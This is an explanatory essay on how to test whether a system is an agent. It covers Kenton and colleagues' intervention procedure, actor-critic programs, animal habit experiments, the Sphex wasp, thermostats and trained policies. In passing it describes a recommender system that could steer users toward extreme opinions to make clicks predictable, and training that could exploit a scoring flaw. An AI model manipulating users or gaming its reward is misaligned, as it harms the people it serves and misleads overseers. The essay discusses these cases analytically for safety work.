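The observer's choice of settings determines whether the stream meets their definition, with a short journey as its goal. If the observer includes the crossed pipes, the stream fails because it takes the slower route when they are in place. If the only pipe included is the one that sends everything down the left channel, both sides are equally good whenever that pipe is in place, so whatever the water does is a best response and the stream passes.

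### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure labels every decision and utility correctly, and assigns them to the right agents, under five assumptions:

- If we link each decision to the utilities of its own agent that it affects, each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's.
- Agents know about every change to a mechanism and always choose what is best for their utility, taking the policies of other agents into account.
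- When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks between them in the same order of preference.
- Terminal arrows point only to the mechanisms of decisions.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way, as long as nothing is left to chance.

The proof that the procedure finds every decision is short. The experimenter gives the agent a utility of 1 for picking a certain option and 0 for picking any other, and makes sure the choice has no other effects. The agent picks that option, and when the experimenter reverses the payoffs, it changes its choice. The experimenter then cuts the choice off from its effects. All options are now equally good, so the agent keeps to its usual order of preference. Its choice no longer changes with the payoffs, which means the arrow is terminal.

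The proof also has to show that the procedure never labels anything else a decision. This follows directly from the assumption that no terminal arrow points to the mechanism of a non-decision variable, which means the theorem assumes that only decisions pass both cutting tests. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a weak form of the usual assumption that mechanisms are independent, and they acknowledge that the procedure can produce false positives when the assumptions fail.

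Alchian's point about survival suggests a possible false positive. Among hundreds of vending machines with jammed dials, the typical price of the survivors falls towards 3.5 when customers become more sensitive to price. If an insurer paid every machine the same profit whatever it charged, prices would no longer affect which machines closed, and a change in demand would not change the mix of prices. The typical price therefore responds to demand only because prices affect profits, so it passes both cutting tests even though no machine has changed its price.

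One reply is that the market as a whole does make a decision. Kenton and colleagues might accept this, since they are willing to count a thermostat together with its designers as an agent. But if anything that passes the tests is a decision, the assumption has become a definition. The theorem shows that the procedure agrees with the standard mathematical description of games, but it cannot show that the definition is a good one. That depends on whether the definition classifies mice, streams and rocks sensibly, which it has done so far.

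In practice, the procedure can work without the assumption that agents always choose what is best. A mouse that went right 80 per cent of the time before the change and 30 per cent afterwards would be far from perfect, but the experimenter could still detect the change in its policy. The assumption about ties could cause more trouble. With the fan running, a real mouse might develop a habit of going left just because it was lucky there in the first few rounds, and the experimenter could mistake this for a response. Testing many mice would make this mistake less likely.

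### An actor and its critic

Kenton and colleagues developed the procedure partly to settle disputes about how to model AI systems, including one about *actor-critic* systems, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. One part, the critic, predicts the reward for each possible action and adjusts its predictions to match the rewards that arrive. The other part, the actor, takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

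Suppose action A earns a reward of 3 and action B earns 5. The critic learns to predict 3 and 5, so the actor takes B. The experimenter then swaps the rewards. If the critic's predictions are frozen, the actor keeps taking B. If the critic can learn, its predictions become 5 and 3, and the actor switches to A. The actor responds to the rewards only through the critic's predictions. The procedure therefore finds two agents, an actor whose utility is the predicted reward and a critic whose utility is the accuracy of its predictions.

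The AI researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out to Kenton and colleagues in 2019 that a diagram in which only the critic is an agent would seem reasonable. But a critic that cares only about accuracy has no reason to influence the world or its reward, so an analyst using this diagram would wrongly conclude that the system has no such incentive. The switch from B to A shows that the system as a whole does pursue reward. The procedure avoids the mistake by identifying the actor as an agent too. Kenton and colleagues add that a simpler diagram with a single agent that chooses actions for the sake of reward is also accurate.

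They did not argue for the simpler diagram, but Jørgensen and colleagues later proved it correct. The simpler model makes the same predictions as the detailed one for every intervention it can describe, and in it the combined agent always chooses what is best for the reward.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that if none of the parts has a mechanism that responds to anything, the parts cannot together form an agent whose policy changes. This holds only if the description of the group keeps its different inputs apart. The vending machine with a thermometer shows why. It always charges 6 on ordinary days and 7 on hot ones. If the climate became hotter, an observer who recorded prices but not the weather would see the average price rise and might think the machine had adopted a new policy.

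Between these extremes, treating a group as an agent can work to some degree. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, this reduced the error by 88.6 per cent when the median vote decided, and by 95.0 per cent under a system that charges voters for the effect of their votes on others. When one randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, it increased the error by 9.3 per cent. This kind of prediction error measures agency by degree, as MacDermott and colleagues wanted, and still relies on interventions.

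### Two games that the procedure gets wrong

Kenton and colleagues describe two situations in which their procedure fails. Both violate the assumption about separate groups. In one, a human and a robot work together to satisfy the human's preferences, which only the human knows. The procedure identifies their decisions correctly, but it groups decisions by the utility they serve, so it treats the human and the robot as one agent. Kenton and colleagues hope that a further condition, based on what each decision-maker remembers, could distinguish the two. The mistake is minor if the goal is only to find out whether the system contains any agent.

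In the other situation, the procedure misses an agent completely. Suppose Ann decides whether to keep bees, and her neighbour Bob decides whether to plant an orchard. Bob wants to make a profit, and an orchard is profitable only if there are bees nearby. Ann has no interest in honey but loves to look at blossom. Her bees affect Bob's profit and his trees affect her view, but her bees can affect her view only by changing what Bob decides.

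The experimenter looks for Ann's reasons while holding Bob's policy fixed. Her beekeeping then can't affect the blossom, so she has no reason to change what she does, and the experimenter concludes that she makes no decision. But she may be keeping bees so that Bob will plant his trees. The theorem rules out this kind of strategy by assuming that each agent treats the others' policies as given. Kenton and colleagues leave open which real agents learn to influence others in this way. Many people do, for example when they bargain over a salary.

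### Agents that do not respond

Even a solitary agent with a goal can fail to respond, for example because it doesn't know about the change. An experimenter can tell people about the change, but a mouse has to find out for itself, and how long this takes depends on the size of the change.

Suppose the mouse switches sides only when its experience favours the cheese having moved by 30 to 1. After the chance of cheese on the right drops from 0.9 to 0.1, going right fails 70 per cent of the time instead of 30. Each failure multiplies the odds that the cheese has moved by 7/3, and each success divides them by 7/3. The mouse needs four more failures than successes to switch, which takes 10 rounds on average.

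If the chance of cheese on the right drops only from 0.55 to 0.45, the best choice still switches from right to left. But after the drop, going right succeeds 47.5 per cent of the time instead of 52.5, and the mouse needs about 680 rounds to reach the same odds. An experimenter who stopped after 100 rounds would probably conclude, wrongly, that the mouse did not adapt. Some systems, such as a thermostat or a program whose training has finished, cannot learn about the change however long the experimenter waits.

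An agent may also know about the change and not care. A mouse that has just eaten might wander the same way wherever the cheese was. Or the mouse may care about something the experimenter left out of the model, such as a warm patch of floor on the left. The procedure can find a decision only if the model includes the agent's goal, or something that leads to it, and that goal matters enough to shape the agent's policy.

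Finally, an agent may keep the same policy because it cannot do any better. If the ice is so slippery that the mouse is equally likely to end up on either side, both choices succeed half the time wherever the cheese is, so even a starving mouse has no reason to switch. A mouse with its leg caught in a trap cannot go left even if it wants to. Similarly, the firm had no reason to change its price when its customers doubled in number, because the best price was still 6.

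A negative result is therefore weak evidence until the experimenter has ruled out these explanations. Adjusting feeding times, running longer trials, and making the change large enough that the old policy does badly will rule out some of them. A change of policy that disappears when the experimenter stops the choice from affecting the outcome is much stronger evidence, because ignorance and indifference do not produce it.

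### What counts as a mechanism

The experimenter first has to decide which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues criticize Kenton and colleagues for never defining the term, though this is partly self-criticism, since Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both papers. They point out that one can draw the same causal model of a mouse with or without labelling any variables as mechanisms, and that the procedure finds an agent only in the labelled version. Their own measure avoids the problem because it does not use mechanism variables.

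Ryan Carey, who worked with Hammond on causal games, made a similar objection in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' post presenting their paper. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and how accurate an ant's picture of a coming battle must be to count as representing the effects of fighting. He thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to do it.

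Everitt replied that repetition provides a natural way to divide up the variables, as in the appendix about the slot machines. If a task repeats, the object-level variables take a new value in each round, and the mechanisms are the rules that produce those values. This division works well for the mouse, which changes its habits slowly over many rounds. It works less well for a person who reads a notice halfway through a round and changes her plans at once, because the notice is both an input within the round and information about how the world works. The same difficulty arises for the language model in the experiment with the key. It received a description of each grid as text, so the missing door was part of its input and it did not have to learn about the change over many runs.

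This is one of several ways the verdict depends on the observer's choice of variables. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* quotes them to support its own argument.

### Running the experiments

The experiments could also be very numerous, because the basic procedure compares each pair of variables under every combination of values for all the others. If each variable has only two values, the mouse's three object-level variables and three mechanisms could require up to 192 experiments. With 20 variables, the number rises to about 10.5 million. Replying to a reader of the post, Zachary Kenton estimated that the work grows with the square of the number of variables, but this is true only of the number of pairs, which is 380 for 20 variables. In many of the experiments, the system would also need time to learn about the new conditions.

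Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods exist, but they require further assumptions. Kenton also suggested reducing the number of variables by combining them. He expected this would seldom affect whether the procedure finds an agent, although it could change how many it finds, as it does with the actor and the critic.

Everitt gave a different answer in the same discussion. He saw the work's main value as "conceptual clarification" and considered it almost irrelevant whether anyone could run the algorithms in practice. MacDermott and colleagues, including Everitt, later listed the procedure's impracticality as a reason to prefer their own measure. The two positions are compatible, because an experiment can settle what a claim about agency means even if nobody runs it.

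The paper's example of a system that recommends online content supports Everitt's answer. Such a system might push people towards extreme opinions because that makes their clicks easier to predict. To prevent this, Everitt and other colleagues had earlier proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. Their diagram seemed to show that the system would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

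Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if people reacted differently to the recommended content. If the developers had trained the model on records of past clicks, different reactions would produce different records, and so a different model and a different recommendation policy. The policy would therefore depend on how the recommendations change people's opinions, which counts as goal-directed influence under this definition. If the developers had obtained the model in some other way, the policy might not depend on this. The original diagram did not distinguish the two cases, but Kenton and colleagues found the difference without running any trials.

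They could work out how the policy would respond because they knew how developers usually train such systems. Nobody has a comparable description of how a rat forms its habits, so an experimenter who wants to know whether a rat presses a lever to get food has to change what the lever does and see how the rat responds.

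## Experiments on whether animals act for outcomes

Since about 1980, psychologists have run experiments on whether animals act for outcomes. A hungry rat soon learns to press a lever that delivers food pellets. It may press to get the pellets, or each pellet may simply have strengthened its tendency to press whenever it is near the lever, regardless of the result. An observer can't tell which explanation is right while the lever keeps delivering food that the rat likes.

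In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for deciding whether an animal's action is intentional. The everyday explanation for a rat pressing a lever is that it believes pressing causes food and wants the food. If the belief is part of the reason, the rat should press less when pressing stops causing food, and if the desire is part of the reason, it should press less when it no longer wants the food. Heyes and Dickinson required an action to meet both criteria. An experimenter can test the first by changing what the lever does, much like the interventions on mechanisms that Kenton and colleagues describe, and the second by changing how much the rat wants the food.

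Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that nobody can test a claim about a single belief in isolation, because an observer can always keep the claim by changing other assumptions. An observer could still claim that the stuck vending machine wants profit, for example, by assuming that it also fears a boycott. In *Folk psychology won't go away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) replied that they had never expected one experiment to refute a claim about an animal's beliefs. They wrote that they had stressed the practical value of the criteria, not their logical force.

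### Making the food unpleasant

Experimenters test the second criterion by *outcome devaluation*, making the outcome less desirable and then watching the action that used to produce it. In two experiments reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in the other. They then used injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, to make one group averse to the food it had worked for and a control group averse to the other food. After several pairings of food and illness, the rats ate less of that food.

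When the rats returned to the lever, it no longer delivered anything. In both experiments, the rats that had become averse to the food they had earned pressed less than the control rats. Both groups had been ill, and a later test confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The groups differed in which food had been paired with illness, and this could affect their pressing only if they had learned which food the lever produced.

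Adams and Dickinson left the food out of the test because it would have let the rats learn something new. If a rat presses and receives a pellet that now disgusts it, the bad experience can weaken its tendency to press, just as an electric shock would. The rat would then press less even if it had never expected any particular food. Without pellets, the rat's disgust can reduce its pressing only if it combines two things it learned separately, that pressing produced this food and that this food is now unpleasant.

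*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* (Nelson and Killcross, 2013) shows that the result of testing whether rats press a lever for food can depend on whether the lever delivers food during the test. Some of the rats had become averse to the food, but this did not reduce their pressing while the lever delivered nothing. Once the lever delivered the food again, they pressed less than rats that still liked it. From the second test alone, an experimenter might have concluded that these rats had been pressing for the food all along.

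In a more recent design, each rat has two levers that produce different foods, and it eats one of the foods until it has had enough. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports that, in the first five minutes of a test without food, rats pressed the lever for the food they had just eaten less than the other lever, whether or not they had previously received cocaine. Sluggishness or a full stomach would not explain the difference, because either should have reduced pressing on both levers.

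A rat may also have to discover that it no longer likes the food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed for a sugar solution in a single session and then received one injection that made them ill. In the test without sugar, only the rats that had tasted the solution again after being ill pressed less. Similarly, a person who fell ill after eating oysters might order them again and feel disgusted only when the plate arrived. Adams and Dickinson's rats had several chances to discover their dislike because they encountered the food again between illnesses.

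### Food that comes without pressing

Testing the other criterion requires changing the action's effect. In *contingency degradation*, the food comes whether or not the animal acts. *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2017) lists such changes alongside outcome devaluation as ways to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit.

Suppose a rat presses a lever in half of the 3,600 seconds in an hour, and each of those seconds has a 1 in 50 chance of producing a pellet. The rat earns about 36 pellets. The experimenter then adds the same 1 in 50 chance of a pellet to the seconds when the rat does not press. The rat now gets about 72 pellets an hour, and would get as many if it never pressed the lever.

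Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food pellets, and the pellets then start coming just as often when it doesn't press. Pressing is still followed by a pellet as often as before, so if pellets merely strengthen whatever the rat has just done, they should keep strengthening the habit of pressing. But a rat that presses in order to get food no longer has a reason to press. The psychologist Lynn Hammond reported in 1980 that thirsty rats pressed much less for water once it came equally often without pressing.

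This result has another possible explanation, because free food or water also makes an animal less hungry or thirsty and leaves it less time for pressing. In 1989, Dickinson and C. W. Mulatero addressed this by giving rats two actions that earned different rewards and then delivering one of the rewards free. The rats reduced the action that earned the free reward more than the other, although less hunger and less time could have reduced both actions alike.

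Experimenters can go further and make the action prevent the reward. An animal that understood this would do better to stop acting or to do the opposite.

### Chicks that chased their food away

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, built a runway in which chicks had to walk away from food to reach it. Photocells tracked each chick, and a motor moved the food cup in the same direction as the chick but twice as far. If a chick 10 centimetres from the cup ran 5 centimetres towards it, the cup moved 10 centimetres away, and the gap grew to 15. If the chick backed away 5 centimetres instead, the cup followed by 10, and the gap shrank to 5.

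Hershberger tested 40 hungry chicks, giving each ten trials a day for ten days. For half of them, the cup moved twice as far as they did. For the other half, it moved only half as far, so they could catch it by walking towards it for longer than usual. In each half, some chicks saw only the cup move and others saw all their surroundings move with it. After the last day's trials, Hershberger switched off the motor and gave every remaining chick ten trials with a cup that stayed still.

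| What moved | Distance compared with the chick's | Successful trials | Successful trials with the motor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and surroundings | Twice as far | 22% | 97% |
| Cup only | Twice as far | 35% | 100% |
| Cup and surroundings | Half as far | 94% | 96% |
| Cup only | Half as far | 99% | 100% |

The chicks could therefore cope with moving food, but most failed when it retreated faster than they approached. Some ran after it so fast that they slipped and fell. The torpedo with crossed steering wires fails in the same way. Hershberger concluded that a chick chooses what to approach but does not separately choose the movements that get it there. Those movements follow automatically and work only while walking towards something brings it closer.

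A few chicks did better than this account suggests. Chick No. 3, whose whole surroundings moved, succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. It stood sideways, looked at the wall above the cup and sidestepped until a piece of shiny tape was directly in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. If it lowered its head too soon and saw the cup to one side, it chased the cup away like the others. It had found a way to reach the food without changing how it approached things it was looking at.

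When only the cup moved, all but one of the chicks at some stage succeeded four times in a row from the furthest starting point. They did this by walking to a piece of tape on the wall that marked where the cup would meet them. But as they became more skilled, they began to turn towards the cup too early, which sent it away again. Their results got worse with practice, even though they had already used a method that worked.

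Hershberger's experiment is good evidence that these chicks' direct approach to food was not sensitive to its effects. It does not show that chicks are indifferent to food, since these chased the cup desperately, or that no chicken could learn the task. The birds were less than two weeks old and had lived in small cages that were dark for 55 minutes of every hour. Five succeeded less than once a day, so they had few chances to learn that walking away worked. Hershberger accepted that a system able to reorganise itself might eventually correct for the reversal, but he saw no sign that these chicks had begun to.

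The chicks might still be acting rationally on a strong and usually accurate belief that approaching food brings it closer. Evolution may well have given them a fixed tendency to approach, because food outside a laboratory almost never moves like Hershberger's cup. Heyes and Dickinson respond by citing experiments in which approaching cancels a reward. Approach declines when it goes unrewarded, as one would expect. The animal then starts to receive the reward for holding back, which makes it approach again. If it were learning what its actions cause, it should learn to keep holding back. It seems instead to approach whatever it has come to associate with food.

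A chick that had eaten its fill would presumably stop chasing the cup, so its approach might well meet the desire criterion but not the belief criterion. An experimenter who has only devalued the food therefore can't yet say that an animal acts because of what its action causes.

### Habits in rats and people

An action can also stop depending on whether the animal wants the outcome. Christopher Adams, who ran the 1981 experiments with Dickinson, reported in 1982 that devaluation reduced lever pressing in rats that had earned 100 rewards but not in rats that had earned 500. Psychologists call the second group's pressing a *habit*, a response that the surroundings trigger regardless of the outcome's current value. These rats formed the habit because pressing earned food, but their desire for the food no longer guides it.

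In experiments reported in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, rats learned to press a lever for food pellets while hungry and were tested when no longer hungry. Rats with less training pressed less if they had already tried the pellets while not hungry. After longer training, this earlier experience had no effect. A second experiment traced this to the rats' greater experience of eating the pellets while hungry, rather than to the extra pressing. An overtrained rat might therefore keep pressing because it has learned to value the pellets highly, and if so, it is still acting for an outcome.

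Researchers have found it hard to produce habits in people by the same method. The main success came in 2009, when Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, some for one day and others for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterward, the people trained for one day pressed less for that snack, but those trained for three days kept pressing.

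De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then reported five failures to find such an effect. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had 2 training trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, so pressing that side's pedal no longer served any purpose. The extra training did not make the students more likely to keep pressing it.

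The last of the five experiments closely followed Tricomi's. People who trained for one day pressed about 2,100 times on average, and those who trained for three days pressed about 11,400 times, more than five times as many. Everyone then ate as much as they wanted of one snack, either popcorn or M&Ms. In the test, pressing for that snack dropped relative to pressing for the other snack by practically the same amount in both groups, 1.41 presses a second after one day of training and 1.39 after three.

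De Wit and colleagues suggest some reasons why people might differ from the rats. Rats that can choose between two responses during training stay sensitive to the outcome even after long practice, and three of the human experiments offered such a choice. People may also form habits but override them when they have time to think. Participants did sometimes press for unwanted snacks, possibly out of habit, but how much they did so did not depend on training.

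Two later groups, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also failed to repeat Tricomi's result. Most of their participants hardly changed their pressing after devaluation, even with a single day's training, and the groups concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that more practice adds nothing. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, propose that many of these people still wanted the food. They may not have eaten enough, or they may have meant to save the snacks for later.

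To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. After training, they told participants that each gold bar would now cost them money. Among 107 students, three days of training again produced no more habitual pressing than one day. A statistical analysis put 71 students in a group that clearly adjusted to the change and 36 in a group that adjusted less. The first group included 56 per cent of the students trained for one day and 77 per cent of those trained for three, the opposite of what one would expect if practice created habits.

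Students who rated the devalued picture as more pleasant also tended to change their pressing less, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar relation when they reanalysed data from the two earlier groups. These correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so unsuccessful devaluation probably explains some of the apparent habits but perhaps not all. Announcing a loss of money could also have made participants think harder about the task than eating until full would.

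Contingency tests have not solved the problem. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, report that a version in which responding prevents the reward did not detect habits in people either. These failures don't mean that people have no habits. But before calling a response a habit because it continues after devaluation, an experimenter has to check that the person no longer wants what it produces.

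### The wasp and the cricket

The best-known story about inflexible behaviour concerns the digger wasp *Sphex*. She paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes in alone as if to inspect it, and comes out to pull the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres away while she is in the burrow, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. According to the usual version, one wasp did this forty times and never pulled the cricket straight in. Dennett retold the story for thirty years, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent.

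*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the wasp experiment to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre saw one wasp repeat her visit to her burrow forty times as he kept moving her cricket. But in another colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. Fabre treated those wasps as exceptions. Around 1900, the American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test on a related species, and their wasp skipped the visit after they had moved her prey four times.

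Most cognitive scientists took the story from a 1963 book by Dean Wooldridge, an engineer. Keijzer found that Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his probable source described it in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Keijzer thinks the story survived partly because it suited opposite views of the mind. Fabre used it to distinguish insects from humans, while later writers used it to suggest that human minds are mechanical too.

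Jane Brockmann's 1985 test was the most systematic. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as 15 positions near the burrow.

| What the wasp did | Number of wasps |
|---|---|
| Repeated the visit all 15 times | 12 |
| Pulled the prey in without returning to the usual position | 10 |
| Gave up looking for the prey | 5 |
| Did not finish for other reasons | 4 |

Moving the cricket once is only a disturbance, like pushing the torpedo off course. Moving it every time changes the result of leaving it outside, so a wasp that starts taking it straight in has adjusted to the change. This is some evidence of adaptation, but weaker than Keijzer's retelling might suggest. A wasp with a fixed rule to skip the visit after several interruptions would do the same. The Peckhams' wasp needed four interruptions on each of two days and seven on another, so she did not seem to retain what she had learned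 from one day to the next.

The wasps that kept repeating the visit are also weaker evidence against acting for outcomes than they seem. Walter Teschner pointed out in 1959 that some digger wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so skipping it would require a new movement. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and going back in helped keep the prey from getting stuck. If so, a wasp might repeat the visit because it was still useful, just as the firm kept its price at 6 when its number of customers doubled.

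Other parts of a digger wasp's behaviour look much more flexible. Gerard Baerends studied a species that maintains several nests at once and supplies each with caterpillars. He changed the contents of artificial nests and found that a wasp's morning inspection determined how many caterpillars she brought, even into the following day. Yet when he moved the caterpillar, a wasp of the same species could repeat the burrow visit up to twenty times. She could still be following a fixed rule, like the vending machine with a thermometer, when she adjusts to what she finds in a nest, but nobody could infer that rule from her behaviour at the burrow entrance.

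### Different verdicts on the same animal

Results can differ even between two actions that the same animal performs for the same reward. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse. After one session in which this sequence earned them a sugar solution, half of the rats immediately received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. The others received it six hours later, too late for them to connect the illness with the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first action just as much.

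In another experiment, all the rats had the injection straight away, then half tasted the sugar again and the others tasted only water. The rats that tasted the sugar again did less of the first action than the others, but the extra taste made no difference to the second action. Balleine and colleagues suggest that an action close to the reward depends on a learned attraction that illness can weaken directly, while an earlier action depends on what the rat has learned about the reward's value by tasting it. The second action may therefore have passed the devaluation test for much the same reason that a sick chick would stop approaching food.

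Nelson and Killcross found a similar difference between an earlier and a later step in rats with a lever-pressing habit. Devaluing the food did not reduce how often the rats pressed the lever, but it did reduce their visits to the tray where the food arrived. The drop in visits confirms that the rats no longer valued the food, so a failed devaluation can't explain their continued pressing. An observer could reach opposite conclusions about whether these rats acted for food, depending on whether they watched only the lever or only the tray.

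Whether even a single response is goal-directed can depend on the conditions. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people responded out of habit when they had to act very quickly, but took account of their goal when they had longer to prepare. A claim about whether an animal's behaviour is goal-directed therefore has to specify the action and the conditions. A rat that presses a lever to get food today may press it out of habit after another month of training, and may meanwhile be learning to pull a chain to get the same food.

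## Thermostats, trained policies and the processes that made them

A rat's habit is explained by the training that formed it, and many machines' rules are similarly explained by how the machines were made. These rules do not change after the machine leaves the factory, but whoever or whatever made the machine would have produced a different rule if the world had worked differently. The result of an adaptation test can therefore depend on whether the observer tests the machine alone or together with the process that created it.

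### The thermostat

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermostat. Suppose it turns on a heater whenever a room is below 20 degrees. In winter the room loses 1 degree an hour and the heater adds 2, so a room at 18 degrees reaches 20 in two hours. If someone opens a window and the temperature drops, the heater comes on again.

Now someone replaces the heater with a unit that cools the room by 2 degrees an hour. At 18 degrees the thermostat turns it on, and the room falls to 15 degrees after one hour and 12 after two. With the unit off, the room would have cooled by only 1 degree an hour, but the thermostat's rule depends only on the temperature and doesn't take into account what the unit does. Kenton and colleagues therefore do not count the thermostat as an agent.

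If the thermostat's designers had known that it would control a cooler, they would probably have made it switch on above 20 degrees instead of below. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. This is compatible with the verdict that the finished thermostat alone is not an agent, because the designers could have changed the switching rule to suit a cooler, but the finished thermostat can't.

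Some systems are still not agents when the creation process is included. The rock and the stuck vending machine fail because neither the weathering nor the accident to the dial depended on what the result would do. The valve and the plumber pass together, because the plumber chose the valve to fit the pipe. We can therefore tell the rock from the valve by asking how each originated, although compression scores do not distinguish them. An observer cannot answer that question by watching the valve, and must either change the pipe before the plumber buys a valve or already know how plumbers choose valves.

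### Policies frozen after training

Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to earn more. The policy often stops changing when training ends. They count the training process as an agent but say that the policy it produces is, in general, not one.

For example, a program might learn a video game in which a coin appears on the left or right and two buttons move the player. After training, it always presses the button on the coin's side. If a programmer then swaps what the buttons do, the frozen policy moves the player away from the coin every time, much as Hershberger's chicks drove their food away. Training in the swapped game would have produced the opposite policy.

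Which system to test depends on what the observer wants to predict. To predict how a copy already on sale will perform with swapped buttons, the observer should test the frozen policy. If the developers are about to train a new version, and the scoring has a flaw that a player could exploit, the training process matters more, because it may well produce a policy that does so.

However, frozen policies can sometimes adapt. Suppose the game swaps the buttons at random before each round during training, and the program can remember its last press and what followed. It can learn to press one button, see which way the player moves, and choose the correct button for the rest of the round. After training, its stored numbers no longer change, but it can still adjust to a swap after one press. If a programmer made each button work only when pressed twice, the same policy might fail until someone retrained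 it.

In *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, Ånestrand (2024) worked out formally how a description of learning can turn into a description of an agent. As with the slot machines, a single arrow from the rule for rewards to the policy sums up many rounds of training. An experimenter who switched off the learning and then changed the rewards would not find this arrow.

### Reflexes and proper agents

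Evolution is also a creation process. When Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, Tom Everitt answered that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. He saw it as reflecting a decision by evolution, just as the thermostat's agency comes from its designers. If a hot object were on a spring that pushed it after the hand, the reflex would still pull the hand away, even though this would not help. If hot objects had always behaved like this, natural selection might have favoured a different response.

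It is a stretch to call natural selection's effect on reflexes a decision. Selection works like the market in Alchian's example, where the typical price changed although every price dial stayed jammed. Animals with suitable reflexes left more descendants, and no animal's reflex had to change. If we counted this as a decision, we would also come close to counting a river as an agent when it sweeps rocks through a pipe until one sticks, since a wider pipe would catch a larger rock.

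Everitt suggested a narrower category of "proper agents", which are agents in themselves and do not merely inherit their agency from design, training or evolution. People qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He thought an ant fighting for its queen probably would not quite qualify, but he described these ideas as half-developed.

The line between agents and other systems may not be sharp. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. They borrow Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They also suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts and how much worse it does after a change than before. The game-playing policy with a memory, for example, adapts to swapped buttons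 within one press, but may need retraining to adapt to any other change.

In a long critique of Kenton and colleagues' paper, Roman Leventov objected that most people think of agents as physical systems. A thermostat together with its design history is a physical object only on the unusual view that objects extend through time and any collection of them can count as another object. He also noted that a "learnt policy" may mean an abstract description of behaviour or a file that stores it, and that neither is intuitively an agent. He would have reserved the word "agent" for the physical machine that acts on the policy.

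He is right that people would ordinarily say the designers wanted a warm room, not that the designers and thermostat together wanted it. This way of speaking works for the thermostat, because we can say that informed designers would have built a different one. It is harder to apply to a trained policy, because no person chose the policy's details. The developers chose the rewards, and the training process turned those rewards into particular actions. A safety analyst has to study that process whether or not anyone calls it an agent.

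### Whose learning put the control in place

The philosopher Fred Dretske also thought that history matters, but he thought it matters whose history it is. In "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999), he argued that a purposeful action needs more than a thought followed by a movement, because "the thinking must explain the doing". *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains that, in his view, beliefs indicate the conditions in which a movement will occur, given the right desire, and belief and desire together are the reasons for the movement.

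Dretske distinguished the event that triggers a movement from whatever arranged the system so that the event has that effect. When a fall in temperature turns on a heater, the fall is the trigger, and the thermostat's wiring explains why the fall turns on the heater rather than ringing a bell. An engineer connected the thermostat's temperature sensor to the switch because the sensor indicates temperature, so the reason belongs to the engineer. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever when it hears a tone, because pressing then brings food. Something in its brain that indicates the tone has come to control its pressing because it indicates the tone. This happened through the rat's own learning, so Dretske would allow that the rat has a reason.

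Dretske's view is hardest to apply to behaviour that is flexible without being learned. *Feedback is central to agency* gives the example of a tree, which grows less where something blocks its sunlight and whose roots adapt when its water source moves. As far as anyone knows, the tree does this without searching internally for the best option. On his view it does not act for reasons, because evolution put these responses in place. Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, observe that biologists nevertheless explain organisms' behaviour by a capacity to react to changes in goal-driven ways. They ask whether such agency is real in bacteria and plants, which have no nervous system, or only a useful fiction.

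In an adaptation test, by contrast, a gardener might keep the soil on one side of the tree damp with water too salty for it to use. If the roots keep growing towards the damp soil, the tree is following a fixed rule, like the vending machine with a thermometer. If they turn away after getting no usable water there, the tree is responding to the results of its growth, even if this ability is inborn. Someone could call that response a simple form of learning, which would make Dretske's line between learned and innate control hard to draw.

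The criteria disagree about other systems too.

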